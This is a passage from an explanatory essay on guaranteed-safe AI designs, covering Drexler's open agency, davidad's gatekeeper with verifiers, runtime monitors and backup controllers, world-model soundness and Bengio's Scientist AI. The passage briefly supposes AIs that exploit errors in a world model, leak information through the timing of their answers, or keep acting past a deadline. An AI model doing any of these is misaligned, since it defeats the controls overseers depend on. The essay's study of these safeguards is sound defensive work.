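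The result from Srinivasan and colleagues that bears most directly on open agencies is that no form of review they tried reliably closed the gap. They tested separate reviewers, programmers who reviewed one another, and review by the manager, each with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, a single agent responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it.

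This is evidence against the premise that dividing up work and adding reviewers ensures that somebody will catch a problem. It is weaker evidence against the critics in Drexler's model, which review a whole plan before anyone acts on it, while these reviewers approved one piece of code at a time. The teams also had no human members, and every model came from Anthropic.

Separating AI systems to hinder collusion can also hinder honest cooperation. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) ran 77 scenarios in which several people shared a resource, such as a clinic's calendar or a computing budget. Either one agent served everyone, or each person had their own agent. In the computing scenarios, a single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result, while separate agents achieved 30% if they could exchange messages and 7% if they could not. As teams grew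 from four agents to sixteen, the share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that did anything at all fell from 82% to 25%.

Drexler calls the conditions that disrupt collusion practical and often desirable in their own right. These scenarios cast doubt on that claim for large numbers of agents, separate objectives and restricted communication, at least where the agents have to share something. They are weaker evidence about critics who only need to read a plan and report its faults. Restricting messages was also not always harmful. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents did better without direct messages, though they could still read shared patient notes.

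In the computing scenarios, adding a lead told to put the most valuable work first also helped, and Claude teams of four or eight with a lead did better than the single agent. But giving one AI responsibility for a whole project makes its blind spots more dangerous. In an open agency, a person could lead instead, but would still depend heavily on what the AI critics reported.

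## Davidad's design: modelling, planning and acting kept apart

In Drexler's open agency, people choose among plans with the help of AI critics, which may all miss the same danger. Davidad's design relies less on opinions of a plan, because software must check a proof before an AI may act. People still have to judge the assumptions behind the proof, and much of the design is meant to help them do that.

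Davidad's first draft, posted in December 2022, describes an AI that could help humanity through the "acute risk period", the years in which one failure or misuse of advanced AI could be catastrophic. The draft separates modelling, planning and acting. People and AI systems build a model of the world and write down what people want. An AI then uses the model to plan, and other systems act on the plan in real time.

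Davidad's precedent for this separation is MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan its moves. He thought MuZero could probably still beat GPT-4 at Go, which suggests that the separation need not make an AI weaker. But davidad's design works only if people understand the world model, and MuZero's developers did not train its model to be readable, so he called this part of the plan more speculative.

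### Four hypotheses

The 2022 draft rests on four hypotheses:

- Scientific sufficiency: people and AI can build a world model that is accurate enough about the things that matter, and that a group of people understands as well as scientists understand existing science.
- Deontic sufficiency: people can list features of the future that, if all kept near zero, make a catastrophe very unlikely, and available technology can keep them there. ("Deontic" means concerned with what is forbidden or required.)
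- Model-checking feasibility: software, with help from AI, will be able to prove how well a trained AI performs in the world model, and will be able to do so soon enough for developers to adopt the method.
- Time-bounded optimisation: developers can train a capable AI to pursue a goal only until a deadline, so that it has no reason to fix the course of events after that.

Davidad was "pretty confident" of the last hypothesis and thought the others quite plausible. The first requires the most work. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an April 2023 explanation by Kolly and Segerie that davidad proofread, reports that he agreed the model would be one of humanity's most significant science projects, but expected it to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

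He also argued that if any hypothesis were false, people would find out before deployment, so the plan would fail without causing a catastrophe. The argument is convincing for model checking, because a failed search for a proof is obvious and the AI stays switched off. It is less convincing for the first two hypotheses, because if the model omits a mechanism or the specification omits a kind of harm, the proof can succeed with no sign of trouble. The design therefore includes AI systems to find such omissions.

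### How work passes through the 2022 design

Suppose several governments want an AI to plan their response to a pandemic. An agenda-setting system first helps their representatives agree on which principles and outcomes are open to negotiation.

AI modellers then write equations for how the disease spreads, how people travel and how quickly factories can make vaccine. People review the equations much as programmers review one another's code, and a version-control system records each change to the model, who approved it and where the reviewers disagree. Some modellers look for events that the equations allow but an expert would find very surprising, such as vaccine stocks that grow while every factory is closed.

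Other AI systems, called elicitors, help the representatives express their wishes in the formal language of the model. Some look for outcomes that satisfy every stated wish but that people would hate. If the governments have asked only for few deaths and low costs, an elicitor might present a plan that locks everyone indoors for three years. A second version-control system tracks the wishes, which need revising whenever the model changes.

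The next stage is planning, in which reinforcement learning trains policies on the model. A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action for each situation. A verified simulator searches for ways the current policy could go wrong, assuming the worst wherever the model doesn't specify what happens, and training continues on the failures it finds. An AI speeds up this search but, as with the proof checker mentioned earlier, cannot corrupt the result.

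Training produces several policies that weigh the governments' wishes differently. A bargaining solver calculates how much each government would gain from each policy, and picks one where any change that helped one government would hurt another. The representatives then read reports on this policy and on what would probably happen without it, and vote on whether to deploy it. Kolly and Segerie point out that the solver leaves the hardest political questions open: whether the parties are countries, religions or generations, and how much weight each one gets.

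Once deployed, the top-level policy makes only broad decisions, such as how many doses each region receives. It hands detailed work, such as routing the lorries, to narrower policies that run for a very short time. The large ensemble of AI estimators described earlier works out the state of the world for all these policies.

### The gatekeeper

Davidad's 2024 thesis for ARIA makes the design much smaller. Each application, such as a supply chain or a medical device, gets its own world model, specification and guarantee, so nobody has to model a whole civilisation at once. The thesis calls the resulting workflow a gatekeeper, because an AI may act only where a checked guarantee covers its actions. The gatekeeper has three AI components, all adapted from the most capable general models:

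1. A modeller works with people to write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, along with specifications of safety and of success.
2. A prover searches for proof that a system's chance of violating the safety specification is below some limit. It delivers the proof as a certificate, which a simple program can check.
3. A training process turns a powerful general model into a specialised controller whose behaviour is comparatively easy to verify.

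The first component replaces the modellers and elicitors of the 2022 design, the second replaces the verified simulator, and the third replaces the planner. Version control, bargaining and the final vote remain as tools and procedures for the people around the AI.

Davidad also helped to define the wider family of approaches to which the gatekeeper belongs. According to Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a guaranteed safe AI system is one that carries a quantitative safety guarantee, produced by a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The definition sets three conditions:

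- The specification expresses how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.
- The world model covers all potential future effects of the AI and its surroundings that bear on the specification and, where feasible, overstates what could happen.

The guarantee can be a proof, a limit on a probability, or an estimate that approaches the right answer as the computer runs longer. The last kind is weaker, because the estimate may still be wrong when somebody has to act on it. The condition on the world model is the hardest to meet. The model of the lift in the earlier example doesn't meet it until the engineer adds the passenger who forces the doors.

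The definition does not require people to understand the AI itself. When asked about AIs that develop hidden aims in training, davidad replied that the important problem is capable but harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A proof can rule out that behaviour, whatever its cause, if the world model includes the situation and the specification forbids the harm.

### From data to deployment: balancing a grid

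Davidad's thesis names electricity grids as one candidate for an early demonstration. Grids fit its criteria well because the science is known and the difficulty lies mainly in the number of components. The AI can also be compared with existing controllers, and fear that it will be unreliable is what holds back its use.

ARIA funded a group at Oxford to do preparatory work on grid balancing. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* describes the problem as coordinating millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries, which together could provide as much flexibility as several large power plants. Many AI agents learning together could do this, but without safety guarantees. Thomas Morstyn, the project's leader, told the University of Oxford that the lack of rigorous safeguards was the fundamental obstacle to industry adoption. The group has worked on test problems of increasing size and published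 a coordination method in 2026. ARIA has since cancelled the funding round that would have supported further work on such physical applications, although its *Safeguarded AI* page still lists grid balancing as a possible demonstration.

In a simplified, hypothetical example of the workflow, a town gets its electricity through one cable that can carry 100 megawatts (MW). Its residents own thousands of electric cars, and the grid company wants an AI controller to decide, minute by minute, how fast the cars charge.

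An AI modeller reads the network plans, the cable's data sheet and five years of demand measurements, and drafts a model of the load on the cable. The company's engineers audit the draft. The model gives some events a probability, such as a charger ignoring a command. It gives some quantities only a range, because nobody could defend a single probability for them. For example, demand from homes and shops can reach 90 MW and rise by up to 2 MW a minute, but the model assigns no probability to any particular rise.

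The engineers and the modeller then write the safety specification, which requires the chance of the load exceeding 100 MW on a given day to be below one in a million. A separate requirement is that the cars must be ready by seven in the morning.

The controller learns by trial and error on the model, without touching the real cable. Whenever the verifier finds a case where the controller would overload the cable, that case goes back into the training. The prover then looks for a proof that the controller meets the specification in every case the model allows, and a small program checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the company's managers and the town's representatives review the guarantee and its assumptions before deciding whether to switch the controller on. If the prover finds no proof, the controller stays off, however well it performed in simulation.

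### Limits on how long and how far an AI may act

The controller's guarantee covers a fixed period, such as one day. When that period ends, the controller needs a new guarantee or has to hand over control.

A formula from Dalrymple and colleagues shows why the length of the period matters. If the chance that the world model is wrong at any one step is at most ε, a controller that provably satisfies its specification in the model for *n* steps will also satisfy it in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000 and a step lasts half an hour, this lower bound is 99.5% over a day but only 17% over a year.

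Dividing the year into 365 days improves the yearly figure only because engineers can compare the model with new data between days and correct it. Shorter periods also make proofs easier to find, because each proof has to cover fewer possible futures.

The 2022 draft suggested a limit of some decades for the top-level policy, while Kolly and Segerie give the example of a week, with a minute for the narrow policies beneath it. The shorter limit matters because people can start again after a bad week but not after a bad thirty years. Developers would train the AI to respect its deadline with rewards that turn negative if it continues too long. Kolly and Segerie call this a shutdown timer, unlike a shutdown button, which people could press at any moment. As with any training method, the reward does not ensure that the AI learns to stop on time, so the verifier would also have to check that it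 does.

A runtime monitor compares incoming data with the world model and raises an alarm if the two don't match. Switching the AI off is not always a safe response, since a self-driving car, for example, must still be steered to the side of the road. Guaranteed safe AI systems therefore have a backup controller, which performs less well but is safe in a wider range of situations.

A backup controller also makes the main one easier to verify. In a simplex arrangement, the verifier has to show only that the backup could still take over and keep the system safe, rather than prove that the main controller is safe over a long period. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, describes the black-box simplex architecture, a version in which this check needs to look only about two steps ahead.

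Suppose the town's backup controller can only reduce charging, by up to 5 MW a minute, and its first cut takes effect a minute after it takes over. The load is 92 MW, and the AI proposes to add 5 MW of charging. Homes and shops could add 2 MW in the same minute, bringing the load to 99 MW. If the backup took over then, demand could rise by another 2 MW before the first cut, bringing the load to 101 MW. The system therefore rejects the proposal and hands control to the backup while there is still enough room below the limit.

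If the AI had proposed adding 3 MW, the load could have reached 97 MW after one minute and 99 MW after two. From then on the backup would cut charging faster than demand could rise, until only the homes and shops were drawing power, at 90 MW or less. The system would allow this action without anyone needing to know why the AI proposed it, which is why the architecture is called "black-box".

The arrangement still depends on the model being right. Suppose a football match ends and demand rises by 3 MW a minute, which the model rules out. After the AI adds its 3 MW, the load is 98 MW. The monitor detects the unexpected rise and calls in the backup, but demand grows by another 3 MW before the first cut, and the load reaches 101 MW. If the engineers had assumed a rise of 3 MW a minute, the check would have let the AI add only 2 MW and the load would have stayed within the limit, but charging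 would be slightly slower on all other evenings.

Andrew Dickson, a critic quoted at length in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, argues that guarantees about the physical world will at best cover short periods. The simplex arrangement handles this problem well when there is a safe fallback, such as having cars stop charging, but it doesn't help when an action, such as selling a new drug, can't be undone.

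### What davidad keeps from Drexler and what he adds

Davidad took the name "open agency" and many high-level ideas from Drexler, according to Kolly and Segerie. The acknowledgements of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* credit Drexler with the idea of building safe AI from interacting parts that separately specify a problem, solve it and check the solution. The two designs correspond closely:

| | Drexler's open agency | Davidad's version |
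|---|---|---|
| Goals | People write prompts, with budgets and deadlines | People approve a formal specification, with time limits |
| Plans | AI models write several plans that people can read | AI trains policies, which may be neural networks that nobody can read |
| Judgement | Critics compare the plans and people choose one | A verifier checks a policy against the world model and people decide whether to deploy it |
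| Action | Task-focused agents take small steps | A controller acts for as long as its guarantee lasts |
| Monitoring | Independent monitors guide changes to the plan | A monitor compares data with the model, and a backup controller can take over |

Davidad keeps Drexler's separate roles, bounded tasks and human decision before action, but he adds mathematics and changes what people have to understand. Drexler relies on people being able to read the plans, whereas davidad asks them to read the model of the world instead of the policy, because good policies can be far more complicated than the world they act in. For example, the rules of Go fit on a page, but no one can fully explain how the best Go programs play so well.

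Using a proof checker partly solves the problem of critics that make the same mistakes, because it does not share the planner's errors and its result does not depend on a vote among critics. But the problem returns when people and AI build the model. If the AI that writes the equations and the AI that looks for surprises have both learned the same mistaken theory, they will miss the same error, and a valid proof will rest on it.

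### Does the whole problem end up in one part?

In July 2022, five months before davidad's post, Nate Soares answered an imaginary Drexler in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI, doubted that dividing the work could help. In Soares's view, either the separate services would lack what makes intelligence powerful, and so be irrelevant, or one of them would contain enough general intelligence to pose the whole alignment problem on its own. Soares also expected undivided systems to improve so quickly that they would end the world before people with limited services could save it.

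Responding in the comments on his post, davidad accepted that one part of the design would be very powerful. He placed that part in the planning stage, where the specification and the model checker would direct it at the right objective. He also accepted that his design avoids the central problem, if the central problem is building a system to which humanity could happily defer forever. He presented the design as a compromise while AI was advancing faster than the theory of how to align it.

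One commenter thought that davidad's standard was too demanding. The commenter saw the central problem as building a system that learns enough that people don't know to do some impressive task in the real world, without killing them. The commenter guessed that the system would gain this knowledge in the first stage, when AI builds the world model and no proof constrains it. Davidad replied that the first stage would mostly consolidate science that people already understand. The superhuman ingenuity would go into engineering, which belongs to the planning stage and has to pass the verifier.

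This reply is good for tasks that existing science covers, such as running a power grid, but weaker for tasks that need new science, such as reversing ageing. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts a similar boundary, recommending the approach for fields with solid scientific understanding and for AI that cannot discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. If a planner used physics missing from its world model, its plan might be safe in the model but deadly in reality.

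The reply also does not address competition from undivided systems. Kolly and Segerie thought that the 2022 plan would require major AI companies to stop developing larger models for at least a year, and that it could not begin until AI was close to human level. The gatekeeper approach is less demanding because it takes one application at a time, but a safe grid controller does not stop another company from building a dangerous agent.

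Another commenter, who restated part of the plan to test it, raised a difficulty with the planning stage. If some policies pass the check only because of an error in the model, a powerful search for passing policies may well find them. Davidad's answer is to check each policy against a set of models. The set has to be wide enough that, for any harmful scheme, at least one model exposes it, yet narrow enough that useful policies still pass. The commenter thought a small example should be able to show this working, and reported that davidad agreed and had it on his list of things to demonstrate.

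In the example of the town's cable, the width of the set can make the check too strict or too lax. If the engineers allowed for demand rising by up to 20 MW a minute, the check at 92 MW would reject every action, even adding no charging. If they allowed for only 1 MW a minute, the check would let the AI add 6 MW, and an ordinary rise of 2 MW a minute could then overload the cable.

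## The world model: describing reality without claiming to know it exactly

The check on the town's charging controller can be too strict or too lax, depending on how the engineers describe their uncertainty. They estimated the probability that a charger would ignore a command, but gave only a range for demand from homes and shops. Davidad's approach needs both kinds of description because engineers can measure some uncertainties but can't justify a probability for others.

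### What the model has to answer

Dalrymple and colleagues say a world model must predict what would happen in the world if an AI gave a particular output. A guarantee about physical harm needs such a model, but a guarantee about outputs alone does not. A verifier that examines only the controller can confirm that it never tells a car to draw more than 7 kilowatts (kW), but cannot confirm that the cable can supply 4,000 cars drawing 7 kW each.

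The model needs only enough detail to express the specification, so it can leave out most of the world. The cable's model, for example, must contain the load in megawatts but not the colour of the cars. Leaving out detail can make proofs easier but predictions less accurate. The model should also record the conditions under which each of its parts applies, since a demand curve based on mild winters may be inaccurate at minus 15 degrees. Some specifications compare what happens with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing, and no sensor can record that hypothetical outcome.

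### Ranges of probabilities

The uncertainty about demand is Knightian, meaning that nobody can give it a single probability. Treating every possibility as equally likely does not solve the problem, because the result depends on how the possibilities are described. Suppose an engineer knows only that a car with a 50 kilowatt-hour battery takes between 5 and 10 hours to charge, and so draws between 5 and 10 kW. The chance that it draws more than 7.5 kW is one in three if every duration is equally likely, but one in two if every power is equally likely. Davidad's 2024 thesis gives a general reason for keeping Knightian uncertainty separate: some sets of possibilities have no natural probability distribution.

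A credal set represents such uncertainty as a convex set of probability distributions. Suppose the chance of overloading the cable is 1 in 1,000 on a very cold day and 1 in 100,000 on any other day. Forecasters agree only that the chance *p* of a very cold day tomorrow is between 10% and 30%. Each value of *p* gives one distribution, and the credal set contains them all. The chance of an overload is

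*p* × 0.001 + (1 − *p*) × 0.00001

This comes to 0.000109 if *p* is 10% and 0.000307 if *p* is 30%. The company can promise only that the chance is at most 0.000307, or about 3 in 10,000.

"Convex" means that blending any two distributions in the set gives another distribution in the set. For example, an equal blend of 10% and 30% gives 20%. This makes the verifier's work easier. The chance of an overload changes linearly with *p*, so the worst case is always at one end of the range and the verifier only has to check the two ends. Davidad noted in a 2022 draft that researchers have discovered versions of this theory many times. One version is infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed with AI safety in mind.

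### Vague but not wrong

A sound model may be imprecise, but it must not understate the risk. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a model that puts a temperature below 50 without specifying its exact value. If the temperature is 20, the model is imprecise but correct, and any proof that uses only the upper limit still holds.

The same applies to the cold day. If its true chance is 20%, the chance of an overload is 0.000208 and the company's promise holds by a wide margin. If it is 50%, the chance of an overload is 0.000505 and the promise is false, even though the proof contains no mistake.

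Soundness also matters when engineers simplify a detailed model. They can run the detailed model for a step and then simplify the result, or simplify the starting state and then run the simple model. By Dalrymple and colleagues' definition, the simple model is a sound abstraction if the second method allows every result the first can produce.

Suppose the simple model tracks the cable's load only in bands of 5 MW, and the load can rise by up to 2 MW a minute. A load of 94 MW can reach 96 MW in one minute, so the simple model must allow a move from the 90–95 band to the 95–100 band, and then to the 100–105 band in the next minute. A real load of 91 MW could reach at most 95 MW in those two minutes, but an overload is possible in the simple model, so using it would rule out a safe action even though the model is sound.

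### People as a set of possibilities

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. A program that predicted people that well would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They suggest leaving human choices open instead, so that the model lists what each person might do and the verifier has to show that the specification holds in every case. The lift proof likewise let passengers press any buttons in any order.

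Suppose each of the town's 4,000 chargers has a "charge now" button that overrides the controller and draws 7 kW. If the model allows everyone to press the button at once, the cars could draw 28 MW on top of the 90 MW that homes and shops may need. No controller could then keep the load below 100 MW. If the model allows at most 1,000 people to press it, the total is 97 MW and a proof is possible.

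The engineers might base that limit on the fact that no more than 600 people have ever pressed the button on one evening, but a rumour of a power cut could lead 3,000 people to press it within minutes. Ammann accepts that the approach suits problems involving people only when individual choices average out reliably, as they do under the law of large numbers. That usually requires people to act more or less independently, which they don't do when they are all reacting to the same rumour.

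Widening the set can only weaken a guarantee or leave it unchanged. If the forecasters gave no forecast for tomorrow, the range for the chance of a very cold day would grow from 10–30% to 0–100%. The company's upper bound on the chance of an overload would more than triple, from 0.000307 to 0.001.

Engineers can sometimes avoid this problem by changing the system. They could wire the chargers so that no more than 1,000 overrides work at a time, and the guarantee would no longer depend on what people do with the buttons. Someone who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* made a similar point in the comments on Ammann's post, saying that engineers design things so that simple models will hold, as chip makers do when they follow strict design rules.

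### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models in levels, according to how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. The examples below apply these levels to the town's cable.

| Level | World model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data and the AI's design | A controller trained on past charging records |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read | A neural network that predicts the next minute's load |
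| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough weight to models they trust | An AI proposes many models of demand, and engineers check how it rates their own |
| 3 | One or more causal models that human experts have fully audited | The equations that the company's engineers approved |
| 4 | A model with a proof that it is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics | A load limit derived from the physics of the cable |
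| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | A rule about which commands the controller may send |

Levels 0 and 5 both lack a model, level 0 because its assumptions are hidden and level 5 because its guarantee needs no assumptions. Few physical guarantees could reach level 5, because they would have to hold in every possible world, including one where the cable melts at 1 MW.

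Davidad's thesis aims for levels 2 to 4. One system can mix levels, for instance by using a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it. A guarantee that relies on both models is limited by the weaker one.

### A common language instead of a list of things

Davidad does not want programmers to decide in advance what kinds of things the world contains. His thesis takes this idea from the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that the world's complexity is endless and that developers should build in methods for discovering it. The thesis therefore proposes a meta-ontology, a language for describing kinds of things and how they change. Differential equations are a familiar example, since they describe how quantities change over time but let the user choose the quantities.

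A shared language would let people connect models from different fields. A lockdown changes electricity demand, for example, and vaccine research changes the course of an epidemic. Epidemiologists and grid engineers now use different mathematics, and davidad hoped to unite more than a dozen modelling languages. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the intended result as a single, dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications, controllers and certificates.

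Experts may find it harder to audit what others write in a more general language. Kolly and Segerie report Kosoy's claim that only three people fully understood the posts that set out infra-Bayesianism. Grid engineers would not need to master the theory if good software hid it. They would still need to understand what it means to give a quantity a range instead of a probability, because the guarantee depends on that choice.

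### How small errors add up

Even a good model will sometimes be wrong, and this quickly weakens a guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues give the lower limit on the probability of safety as (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is the maximum probability that the model is wrong at each step and n is the number of steps. If ε is 0.001, the limit is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000 steps, which take less than 17 hours if each step lasts a minute.

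The calculation assumes that the chance of error at each step is at most 0.001, given that the model has been right so far. Suppose the engineers know only that each step, taken by itself, has a 0.001 chance of error. In the worst case, exactly one step in every run of 1,000 goes wrong, and the guarantee over 1,000 steps falls to zero. If the model is instead either right at every step or wrong at every step, the guarantee stays at 99.9% however many steps there are.

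The formula treats every error in the model as a safety failure, which overstates the risk because many errors do no harm. But it can understate the risk if the engineers estimate the error rate from past data and the AI then changes the conditions or exploits the model's errors. Predictions can also get worse further into the future. *World Models* (2026), a survey, reports that when language models serve as world models, their errors compound and their accuracy falls substantially over long sequences.

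The model's error rate also limits what a proof can guarantee. The town's specification allows a one-in-a-million chance of an overload each day. If the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong on any given day, even a perfect proof can only assure the company that the daily risk is at most about one in a thousand. From five years of daily data without a single error, the company could conclude with 95% confidence only that the model's daily error rate is below about one in 600. Confidence in a lower risk has to come from understanding why the model holds, from wide safety margins or from a backup controller.

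### Dickson's objections

Davidad's scientific sufficiency hypothesis requires a world model that is accurate enough and understandable. Andrew Dickson doubts that anyone can build one for the most serious threats from AI.

One objection is that proofs are about symbols, not the things those symbols stand for. Dickson gives the example of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but no guarantee that the lander would touch down safely, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the computer.

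Ammann agrees that every guarantee is about a model, but replies that a sound model is enough. This is correct, but somebody must still judge whether the model is sound, and no proof inside the model can settle that. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. Its developers could not model the soft rubber of the bat exactly, so they approximated it with three extra springs, and the robot could still beat most humans. The example shows that a rough model can be useful, but as Ammann acknowledges, this model had no proven limit on its error, which a safety guarantee needs.

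Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage when engineers can check the assumption, as they can with the fastest recorded rise in demand. They also argue that if nobody can model the world well enough to ensure that an AI meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by any method. This claim is too strong if "ensure" includes ordinary good evidence. A clinical trial can show that a drug is reasonably safe without a model of how it works, though only for patients and doses like those in the trial.

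The paper also argues that an AI could carry out a complicated, catastrophic plan only if the world were predictable enough to model. But the AI's predictions might exist only inside a network that nobody can read. And the AI would need just one plan that works, while the safety model has to cover every dangerous plan.

Dickson next objects that biology and minds are too complex. Dickson argues that to predict how harmful a new virus would be, scientists would have to simulate an entire human body in molecular detail. Ammann replies that a safety check can be simpler. It could test every pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells to see whether any would let the virus in. If none would, the virus cannot infect a person, so there is no need to predict its symptoms. The check would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, a usual drawback of sound models.

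This is a good answer to the claim that only a full simulation would work, but it still requires a reliable model of how proteins interact, and Ammann concedes that the whole scheme is too hard at present. It also covers only one route to harm, since a DNA sequence might instead code for a poison that somebody then manufactures. The co-author who commented on Ammann's post suggested avoiding the biology by having a safety board approve a list of sequences and building DNA machines that can make only those. The proof would then be about the machine, and the board would still make the hard scientific judgement.

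Human minds are harder to model. Ammann does not think the approach is promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. One commenter asked how anyone could even begin to build a sound model of human psychology. Another suggested assuming that people are safe from manipulation as long as an AI sends them fewer than *N* bits in total, and limiting each use of the AI to one bit. Nobody knows a safe value of *N*, and an AI might send extra information through the timing of its answers. An AI that can answer only yes or no would also be much less useful.

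Finally, Dickson objects that nobody can measure the starting conditions in enough detail. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that even with perfect physics, nobody could tell whether a molecule is poisonous without facts about human cells. Ammann replies that exact measurements are needed only if the model must make exact predictions. If the engineers know the cable's load to within 1 MW, they can keep an extra 1 MW free.

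The reply works as long as the range stays small, but in a chaotic system the range grows quickly. If an uncertainty of one millimetre doubles at every step, it exceeds a kilometre after 20 steps. Ammann therefore excludes fields dominated by chaos, and davidad asks in his thesis for applications that are "predictable in principle".

These exchanges leave the hypothesis plausible for one well-understood application, such as a cable. Dickson's doubts are much harder to answer for the 2022 plan, which needed a model good enough to end the period of acute risk from AI. Kolly and Segerie thought such a model would have to cover everything from quantum chemistry upwards, and did not know how much of the living world and human civilisation it would have to include. They also pointed out that ranges help with known unknowns but not with things nobody has thought of.

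### Wide enough to be true, narrow enough to be useful

A set that allows everything is certain to contain reality, but no useful plan would pass a safety check against it. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, calls the claim that sound models can avoid this problem "risible".

Davidad proposes combining worst cases with ordinary probabilities. Suppose each of the 4,000 chargers has a 1% chance of ignoring a command to stop. A model based only on what is possible would have to include the case where all of them fail together, adding 28 MW to the load. If the failures are independent, about 40 chargers will fail on average, and the chance that more than 100 will is less than one in a trillion. The engineers can therefore set aside 0.7 MW instead of 28 MW.

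But a faulty software update could make every charger fail at once. If the engineers can say only that the daily chance of this is between zero and 1 in 10,000, the company can no longer promise a daily risk of 1 in a million. It would have to install a separate switch that cuts the chargers' power, or find a convincing reason to lower the upper limit. People have to choose whether to give each uncertainty a single probability or a range, and the usefulness of the guarantee depends on those choices.

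The problem is especially clear with computers. A commenter on Kolly and Segerie's post asked how a formal model could deal with a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the software's developers. The model might have to treat any unusual input as capable of taking over the machine, which would rule out almost everything. The alternative is to prove the software and hardware correct, which the commenter suspected would be very expensive.

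Kolly and Segerie had suggested starting with a small example, a version of the video game *Super Mario* with Knightian uncertainty built in. A reviewer later wrote in the comments on their post that it was regrettable nobody had made one after two years, and that the lack of prototypes was the reviewer's main concern about the plan.

### World models written by AI

Ammann expects AI to speed up modelling as it has sped up programming, with human experts auditing the results. AI can now build several kinds of world model, but the kind matters for safety. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a language model trained to predict how an environment will respond to an agent's actions in seven domains, including web search and computer terminals. This is a level 1 model, since its predictions come from a network that experts cannot audit line by line. *CASSANDRA* (2026) cites evidence that language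 models struggle with predictions that require arithmetic and are unreliable at checking whether an action is possible.

A language model can instead write a program that serves as the world model. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) explains that people can inspect, replay and verify such a program separately from the AI that wrote it. In one project it describes, a language model turns the rules of a game into Python code, which a planning program uses to choose moves.

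How often the programs are right varies greatly between environments. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) reports how many programs, each written in a single attempt, exactly matched a small simulated environment in every state and for every action. The language model succeeded in 44 of 50 attempts for the Block environment and 40 of 49 for Four rooms, but only 5 of 50 for Lava, 5 of 46 for Unlock and none of 149 for MineSweeper.

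An exact match is a stricter test than soundness, because a program that allowed slightly more than the true environment does would fail it but could still support a guarantee. But the researchers could find every mistake only because they had the true environment to compare with, which engineers modelling a real grid don't have.

Chance makes world models harder to write. Ammann cites WorldCoder, a system that writes world models as code, as evidence that AI is learning to do this. *CASSANDRA* points out that WorldCoder assumes each action has only one possible result. Later systems handle only simple kinds of probabilities, and their developers have not tested them in complicated environments.

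*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that a language model write a world model, a verifier look for counterexamples, and the language model revise its work. The agent would also keep estimating how far its model differs from reality. In one example, a delivery robot's model predicts that a shortcut through a warehouse is safe, but the robot has rarely been there and has never seen the forklifts that use the shortcut, so the verifier should mark the route as uncertified. The paper is a research agenda, and Delgrange notes that current methods for estimating the difference often assume the agent has already explored everywhere.

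ARIA has made less progress on modelling than davidad's thesis envisaged. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, one team has built a library and mathematical models of medicine supply chains. But ARIA has shifted its efforts away from the technical area that was meant to train AI to help experts write world models.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes another use for an explicit world model. Its "Scientist AI" would have no lasting goals and would answer questions instead of acting. The world model would generate theories that explain the available data and give each theory a probability. An inference machine would then use the theories to estimate the probability of an answer to any question. To guard against a dangerous agent, people could ask the Scientist AI how likely the agent's next action is to cause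 harm, and block the action if the probability exceeded a set limit.

Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, suggests writing the theories as computer programs and initially favouring short ones. Each extra bit of length halves a theory's starting weight, so a theory 10 bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. Data then raises the weight of theories that predict well.

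Averaging over theories gives a different answer from a credal set. Suppose one theory, weighted 90%, implies that an action is harmless, and another, weighted 10%, implies a 50% chance of disaster. The average risk is 5%, but a credal set containing both theories gives a worst case of 50%. Averaging permits more useful actions, but it depends on getting the weights right. The starting weights depend partly on the programming language, much as the engineer's answer about the car depended on whether to count hours or kilowatts.

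*AI and World Models* (2026) notes that Bengio and colleagues do not explicitly define the scope of their proposed world model, and that it may include people's social and mental lives. A guardrail for a general-purpose agent would need that coverage, since many of the harms the agent could do would work through people. Davidad's approach can leave human choices open and accept a weaker guarantee, whereas a Scientist AI would have to assign probabilities to them.

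## The safety specification: stating what must not happen

A world model predicts the results of an AI's actions. The safety specification states, in the terms the model uses, which results are unacceptable and how likely they are allowed to be.

### How a specification differs from a reward

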